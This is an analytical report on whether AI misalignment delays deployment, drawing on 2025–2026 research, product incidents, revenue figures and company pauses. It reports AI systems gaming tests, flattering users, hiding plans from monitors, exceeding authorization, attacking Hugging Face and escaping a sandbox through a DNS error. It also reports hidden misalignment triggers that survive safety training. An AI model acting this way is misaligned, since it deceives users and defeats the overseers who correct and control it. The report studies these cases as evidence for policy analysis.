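### Random errors and consistent ones

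Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether stronger models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They split a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of error that comes from variance the error-incoherence.

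Suppose an agent has to record a payment of $1,000. If it writes $900 every time, all of its error is bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it writes $900 half the time and $1,100 the other half, its average is correct, so all of its error is variance, and its incoherence is 1. The average squared error is the same in both cases.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at most questions. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, with about the same accuracy, so the pattern can't be explained by harder questions needing longer reasoning alone.

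Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent, though that trend was noisy.

Incoherent failures support the claim that hard alignment causes delay. Random faults aren't timed to appear after a sale, so they occur in trials about as often as they do later, and buyers can take them into account. General AI will also have to do long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence. They expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal.

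Systematic failure weakens the claim that hard alignment would delay deployment, because a consistent fault may never show up in a trial. For example, as long as no receipts are missing, a bookkeeping agent that aims only to balance the ledgers looks more dependable than one that has the right goal but sometimes mistypes a number, and it would probably sell better.

There are exceptions on both sides. A systematic fault that appears every day would also put buyers off, and random errors can sometimes be easy to remove by running the model several times and combining the answers. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. If an agent has a 70% chance of being right and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five attempts is right about 84% of the time. This helps less when actions are hard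 to undo, such as sending a payment, because a company can't take the action five times and keep the majority result.

The tasks also favoured incoherence over systematic error. Each had a clear right answer, so Hägele and colleagues believe that developers rewarded something close to what they intended. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol look more like that case. The model was newer than any in this experiment, and its exploits were all aimed at getting a better score.

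### Safety training that leaves a fault behind

A developer that finds a systematic fault can try to train it away. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether common remedies remove it.

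In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 0% for a model that was never trained on the insecure code. The conversation training had removed almost all of the misalignment, but the usual test would have missed the rest.

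The difference was much larger when the researchers mixed the good and bad examples instead of training on them in turn. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions and to 22.3% of those in the coding format.

The trigger doesn't have to involve code. A model trained on a mix of safe recipes and poisonous fish recipes behaved well on ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It scored as high on a test of truthfulness as it had before the training, so a check of general quality wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

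Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which a developer tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. The model later behaved well without the instruction, but when it was restored, 11.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

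Anthropic had found a similar problem in a more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had been further trained on human feedback. Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the misalignment in Anthropic's training. Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments are small and artificial and mostly measure answers to questions, so they don't show how often such a model would misbehave while working as an agent with access to a company's files.

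In the two-date model, this kind of safety training shortens v and leaves part of h in place. The remaining fault stays hidden longer if its trigger is rare. Programmers would soon notice misconduct in 22% of answers that looked like code. If the trigger were a phrase that customers almost never used, the developer might sell the model for years without learning of the fault.

### How quickly known faults can be repaired

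Repairing an alignment failure may take only days once someone has found it and built a test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures that already had public tests. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

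For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code for it. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

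The best method reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the agents didn't know about. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But two runs on sycophancy closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers never saw how well their ideas worked.

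A second experiment came closer to what a developer does before a release. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples, although the early version had already had some alignment training.

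These results suggest that v could be small for known faults. Repairing even ten faults one after another, at 48 hours each, would take 20 days. Sixty hours or 20 days is very short compared with the years of delay in the strong version of the claim. The estimate leaves out the time needed to discover each fault and build good tests for it. Good tests matter because methods that the agents developed against a single test didn't carry over to others.

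Chen and colleagues found that some of the automated researchers misbehaved too, cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

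In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that even if the agents are honest, they and their human supervisors could make the same mistakes without noticing, because much alignment research is hard to check. They could then conclude that a new model was aligned when it wasn't. A developer that wrongly believed this would release the model on time, whereas it might hold the model back if it knew alignment had failed.

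Faults that appear only in long projects should also take longer to repair. At 30 minutes per attempt, one machine can train 96 versions of a model in 48 hours. If a fault took three days of agent work to appear, testing 96 versions one after another would take 288 days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, on which researchers usually get quicker feedback. A developer could shorten the wait by testing many versions at once, but would first have to know that there was a fault to look for.

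## What buyers did when products misbehaved

Chen and colleagues' agents, working in a laboratory, repaired known faults within days. A company selling AI has to find the faults while customers are using the product, and lost sales give it a reason to repair only those that put customers off. In several well-known cases, developers responded to visible faults within days or months and kept selling.

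### Insults, flattery and faked tests

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot for its Bing search engine, built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to a limited group of users. Users soon posted conversations in which it had insulted or threatened them. On February 16, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a long exchange in which it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The chatbot tended to misbehave in long conversations, so the next day Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Microsoft began to relax the limits within a week.

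The limits contained the problem without fixing its cause. They also made the chatbot less useful for long conversations, but Microsoft said most people found their answer within five exchanges. On March 8, the company announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. That total included people who used only the ordinary search engine, so it doesn't show that users liked the chatbot, but the bad publicity evidently hadn't driven them away.

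On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. After many users complained, OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and finished about a day later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well on automated tests before release, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. This resembles the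 process Cotra described.

Public criticism was enough to make OpenAI reverse the flattering update, which it did before cancelled subscriptions could have forced it to. Users in OpenAI's trial had chosen the flattering version, so the company would have kept it if it had looked only at their choices.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A product misaligned in this way may therefore sell better than an aligned one.

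Customers like test-gaming less because they soon have to deal with the result. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, programmers complained that it sometimes wrote code that passed their tests without solving the problem. A model can do this by returning the exact answer that a test expects. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, it said that both were 65% less likely than 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks where they were especially likely. If the old model had cheated on 20 of 100 such tasks, each new one would cheat on about seven, so a careful programmer would still have to check.

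Meanwhile, Anthropic took in $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025, three times its revenue for all of 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Test-gaming continued in the industry despite the improvement, and a year later METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a record rate.

### The poor reception of GPT-6.2

The best recent evidence that misalignment costs a developer money comes from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which went on sale on November 17, 2026. Early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, declared tasks finished too soon and gave confusing answers (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

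Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it good at producing what an AI grader would score highly, which may not be what the user meant. By his reading, most of the feedback was negative. The model's difficulty with user intent is close to the bottleneck Wentworth predicted in 2020.

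OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI calculates this figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. The total was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of a little over $60 billion. Unnamed people familiar with the matter largely blamed the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2.

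The dates don't fit that explanation well. GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of the two months, so it can't explain the first six or seven weeks. OpenAI also mistakenly undercharged most users for it at launch. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that subscribers would reach their usage limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol after the correction. Because of the mistake, some heavy users may not have needed to buy extra credits in November.

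OpenAI had also been cutting prices, which can hold revenue down even while customers use more. In September, it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users about its work. That left OpenAI with no new flagship to sell in October. If that contributed to the stall, misalignment did cost OpenAI sales, but because the company withheld the model before any customer could object to it.

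Sales of GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, surged after its launch in September, despite OpenAI's warning that it was more likely to disguise its steps. Its successors did about as well on most alignment tests, according to the safety report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so it is harder to blame misalignment in general. Customers seem to have cared more about whether a model was pleasant and easy to direct than about how it scored on those tests.

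The complaints did affect OpenAI's plans. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote at the launch that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases. The visible faults should therefore be short-lived, but OpenAI has much less reason to work on faults that users don't find unpleasant.

### Why firms limit their agents

Businesses can respond to unreliable AI by giving it less to do, which is more direct than cancelling a subscription. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who work on AI agents and did 20 detailed case studies across 26 fields. They found that 68% of the agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. In 74% of cases, the developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The respondents' biggest difficulty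 was reliability, including telling whether an agent had done its task correctly.

A short limit on the steps an agent takes between human checks makes sense when errors accumulate. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and one mistake spoils the job, it completes about 90% of ten-step jobs but only 37% of 100-step jobs. A firm that has a person check after every ten steps can use the agent now, though the checks take up that person's time. The threshold model predicts this kind of checked use for agents of middling reliability. Poor reliability has delayed unattended agents, but it has not stopped firms from using agents with checks.

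How much of the unreliability was misalignment can't be determined from Pan and colleagues' results. Their survey reached people already building agents, so it probably missed many firms that had given up or never tried. It also took place before the 2026 models came out.

Large companies have since expanded their use of agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported that AI had any effect on their company's earnings. This could be because agents need constant checking, and the cost of the checks cancels out the savings. It could also be because companies have to pay to connect new software to old systems and retrain staff before they see any benefit.

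Across all US businesses, adoption is lower and rising slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures available by August 2026. Each firm counts equally regardless of size, so this share can rise slowly while total spending grows quickly.

Misalignment is probably not what keeps most of the remaining firms from using AI. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) analysed earlier answers to the Census survey and found that the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. Even a perfectly aligned model would not have persuaded a firm that saw no use for AI. However, those answers came from the winter of 2023–24, when AI could do much less, and some owners may have meant that they didn't trust it.

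### Revenue during the security incidents

Buyers do not appear to have avoided OpenAI or Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, although both companies' systems had behaved dangerously. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies reported that test versions of their models had got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic's rose by about 47% to about $17 billion.

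The available figures differ a good deal in quality. The annual figures in Anthropic's prospectus should be the most dependable, because US rules require a company to include audited annual accounts in the prospectus it files before selling shares to the public. Accounts for part of a year need not be audited.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2024 | $386 million | Prospectus, annual accounts |
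| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Prospectus, annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus, probably unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of September | Close to $50 billion | Its chief financial officer, in an interview |
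| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

The figure of nearly $70 billion, from Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, is hard to reconcile with the others. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is an average annual rate of $40 billion, so a fast-growing company could plausibly have ended the quarter at a rate of $50 billion. Bloomberg also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so growth within each company is a better guide than a comparison between the two.

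Anthropic's revenue growth did slow in the third quarter, from more than 140% in the second. The company also added less revenue, about $5.4 billion compared with about $6.8 billion, so the slowdown wasn't just the result of a larger starting point. But the incidents are an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had the more notorious incident and OpenAI's growth picked up. Bloomberg attributes that growth to new models, price cuts and agents. Some customers may have moved from Anthropic to OpenAI even though both had security incidents.

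Large customers in particular kept spending. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports, citing the prospectus, that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September 30, 2026. Existing customers were spending, on average, about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention rate of about 900%.

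Buyers may have stayed partly because the incidents harmed other people. An insurance company that used OpenAI's models to summarise claims lost nothing when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. The models still summarised its claims, so it had as little reason to leave as the accounting practice that passes most of its penalties on to clients.

Investors also bought Anthropic's shares after the company had warned them of the risks. In its prospectus, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, Anthropic said its models could show "self-preserving behaviors" and conduct "resembling blackmail". It added that using AI in its own research might advance capabilities faster than its safety work. It then raised $81 billion in the largest public offering in history, and after an unsteady start its shares traded 45% above the listing price in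 early December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, so investors may have treated the warnings as routine.

### How much delay lost sales could cause

Misalignment may have reduced sales even while they grew fast. A law firm that now lets an agent draft letters might also let it negotiate contracts if it trusted the agent more. Nobody can observe what OpenAI and Anthropic would have earned with better-aligned models. Sales figures also leave out products that developers judged too unreliable to release, so they could understate the cost of misalignment.

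A rough calculation shows how large a hidden loss would have to be to matter. Suppose a developer's revenue multiplies by G each year, and misalignment reduces it at every moment to a share s of what it would otherwise have been. The developer then reaches any given level of revenue later by

ln(1/s) / ln(G)

years. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold. At that rate, a fault that cost it half its sales would have set it back by only about three months.

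| Growth in revenue | Delay if misalignment costs 20% of sales | Delay if it costs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14-fold a year, Anthropic's rate to the first half of 2026 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 47% a quarter, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter | 2 months | 5 months |
| 20% a year, an invented rate for a mature industry | 15 months | 3.8 years |

The record so far is therefore compatible with large losses from misalignment, but even large losses cause only short delays while the market grows this fast. The same faults would cause much longer delays if growth slowed before general AI arrived. They would also cause longer delays if they slowed growth, for example if firms stopped giving agents new kinds of work after a bad experience.

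The calculation assumes that revenue limits how fast a developer can work, which is only partly true. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to keep training new models through several disappointing quarters. But its investors have become less patient, and it recently reduced both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking. It has also signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which it can't pay for from its reserves, so a stall that lasted for years could slow development.

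## Training runs and releases held back in 2026

AI companies have lost few sales to misbehaviour by their models so far, but it has led them to hold back some of their work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed training runs and withheld models from the public. The table lists the main cases and each company's stated reason. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks.

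| What the company held back | How long | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Alignment and security, after the Hugging Face attack | Smaller-scale training |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28, so between ten days and about six weeks | Alignment and security | Smaller-scale training and tests |
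| OpenAI: parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Several weeks, until early September | Misuse and unauthorised actions by the model | Work that met the new security rules |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | A model in training got onto the internet | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Alignment | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
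| Anthropic: release of Mythos | February to June | Danger in public hands, probably misuse | Sales of other Claude models |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Weight security and alignment | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | No end date | Misuse | Sales of existing models |

Only some of these delays are evidence that hard alignment delays general AI. One test is whether the company would have held the work back even if its model had been perfectly aligned. Anthropic would still have held work back to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (its parameters), and OpenAI would still have done so to stop criminals from using Astra to break into computers.

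### Delays that a better-aligned model would have avoided

The clearest case began on September 20. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a research model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error in DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and restarted on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

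A perfectly aligned model would have left the error alone, so this pause counts as a delay from misalignment, but OpenAI used the time mostly to strengthen its security. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These repairs made escape harder, but they weren't evidence that the model would stay inside if it found another way out. The pause was probably short because repairing a network is much quicker than changing what a model tries to do.

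During the same pause, on September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also mentioned poor reporting to users. Both problems are misalignment, because the model was evidently able to stay within its authority and report honestly but didn't do so reliably. News reports nonetheless called this a security concern.

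Persistence can make an agent both more useful and less trustworthy. If a bank blocks a payment until a manager approves it, one bookkeeping agent might stop and report the problem, while a more persistent one might find the manager's password in an old email and approve the payment itself. The second agent finishes more jobs, and its employer may be pleased with it until an auditor discovers the unauthorized approvals.

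The case also suggests that alignment gains in one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, called GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date. OpenAI had tested it on very hard or impossible tasks in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Within four weeks, a research model had got onto the internet and OpenAI had held back Astra's successor.

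It is unclear how much delay, if any, the decision on GPT-6.1 caused. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Customers instead got GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so they waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship. But OpenAI may have planned to release GPT-6.2 in November anyway. In that case, customers went without an intermediate model for a few weeks, but the decision didn't delay the more advanced one.

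### Delays with more than one cause

OpenAI paused some of its research and training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

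OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until August 28, but has not said when that hold began. The hold was in place when OpenAI announced it on August 18, so it lasted at least ten days, or about six weeks if it began right after the July attack. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The attack was a failure of alignment, but Astra's cyber capabilities gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

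OpenAI says it had to guard against two dangers: criminals using Astra for attacks, and Astra attacking computers on its own. It says the second danger also exists while a model is in development. Few criminals could use a model that existed only inside OpenAI, so misalignment probably explains more of the pauses in training than of the delay in Astra's release. Before the release, OpenAI also had to make Astra better at refusing criminals. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

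Anthropic's postponement is even harder to classify. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment than it had, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

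Anthropic had already mentioned the delay to investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26, which put it at "more than a month" and said it was to protect the weights from theft, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. If preventing theft was the only reason, Anthropic would have delayed even a perfectly aligned model. If alignment was also a reason, it might have lengthened the delay or been enough to cause it on its own. Misalignment could therefore account for none, some or all of the six weeks.

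The longest delay in the table probably had little to do with misalignment. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, according to an October post by Amodei that Tech Trenches cites. In April, Anthropic called the model too dangerous for the public, which suggests it was worried about misuse. Anthropic is also holding back general releases until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though Tech Trenches says this hold covers only some newer models.

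### A waiting period for internal use

Anthropic has also begun to delay internal deployment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He says people need time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Nobody would need that time if they already knew the model was aligned, so this delay comes from misalignment or the difficulty of ruling it out.

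The research time lost by holding back a new model depends on how much better it is at research than the model it replaces. If it would make research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets the developer back by only a little over a day, because the developer can keep using the old model in the meantime. A 90-day wait sets it back by about eight days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the setbacks are seven days and 45 days. A rule that causes almost no delay today could therefore cause a substantial one once AI systems do most of the research.

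Developers might get round such a rule by classifying capability research as safety work. Training a model to report its mistakes honestly, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days.

### What the companies say it cost

Both companies say caution has slowed them down. In August, OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On November 18, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These requirements include stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so the slowdown could continue long after the pauses. On November 30, OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real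 competitive cost".

OpenAI has quantified only part of this. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need to run, though this varies a lot between tasks. The monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, which makes much of the extra computing an alignment tax.

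That overhead could eventually delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. If a shortage of computing for monitored models limits a year-long project for half the year, a 20% overhead adds about five weeks. The half-year is hypothetical, and OpenAI could avoid some of the delay by buying more computing. But the delay would recur on every project, whereas the September pause happened once.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. These moves could slow capability research even after pretraining begins.

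The companies have reasons to emphasise these costs. A company that asks the government to restrain its competitors is more persuasive if it has already borne the cost of restraint itself. Anthropic's share price doesn't show how large the cost was. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

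### What rivals did meanwhile

Other developers kept releasing models while OpenAI or Anthropic waited. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

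The cautious companies also kept selling new models. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, during the weeks when it had originally planned to begin pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days later. These releases don't show that Anthropic's postponement had no downside, because companies sell models months after pretraining them. Customers would notice the delay only if the next generation missed its original release date, whether that was in 2027 or another time.

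Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The race models predict this behaviour when waiting means losing to someone else. Yet Anthropic postponed pretraining nine months later, even though Amodei described the leading developers that year as close together, so the policy doesn't fully predict what the company will do.

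Amodei does not hold that deployment should wait until someone solves alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Sam Altman likewise says that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*).

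Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computers can run them and no company can withdraw them later. If the leading US developers paused for two years while Chinese developers continued at the same pace, a comparable open-weight model could arrive about a year before the pause ended. The US developers would still be ahead after a six-week pause, because it is much shorter than the gap.

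### Calls for common standards

Both companies want rules that would stop rivals from gaining an advantage from their caution. OpenAI says it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive level of capability. These levels could be defined partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own progress on perplexity, although it considers this information commercially sensitive.

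In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for legal limits on the rate of unchecked progress and said that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support. He based part of his case on the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Congress passed limits for this reason, misalignment at one company would delay every US developer.

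OpenAI has meanwhile accepted some of the burden of proving that its training runs are safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A full safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Full safety cases are a long-term aim for OpenAI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

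A strict requirement of this kind would create the burden of proof that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. For now, OpenAI decides whether its own case is good enough. It faces the same commercial pressures as before, and a document that its staff prepare and its managers approve may delay a training run by only a few days.

Common rules could also be too weak to cause much delay. Tech Trenches reports that in October, Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The government might therefore be unable to halt a model that sometimes exceeds its authority, like GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI chose to withhold that model.

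Some critics, including Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, think rules would mainly protect the largest companies. Le Pogam says established developers can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules. If he is right, a law might delay new competitors more than the companies closest to general AI. He also says Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would control AI.

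### Doubts about the pauses

Outsiders can't check when Anthropic originally planned to begin pretraining or when it actually begins, as the blog Tech Trenches points out. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a planned date is weak evidence of when a run would have started. If the computers wouldn't have been ready until December, security and alignment would account for only part of a delay to January.

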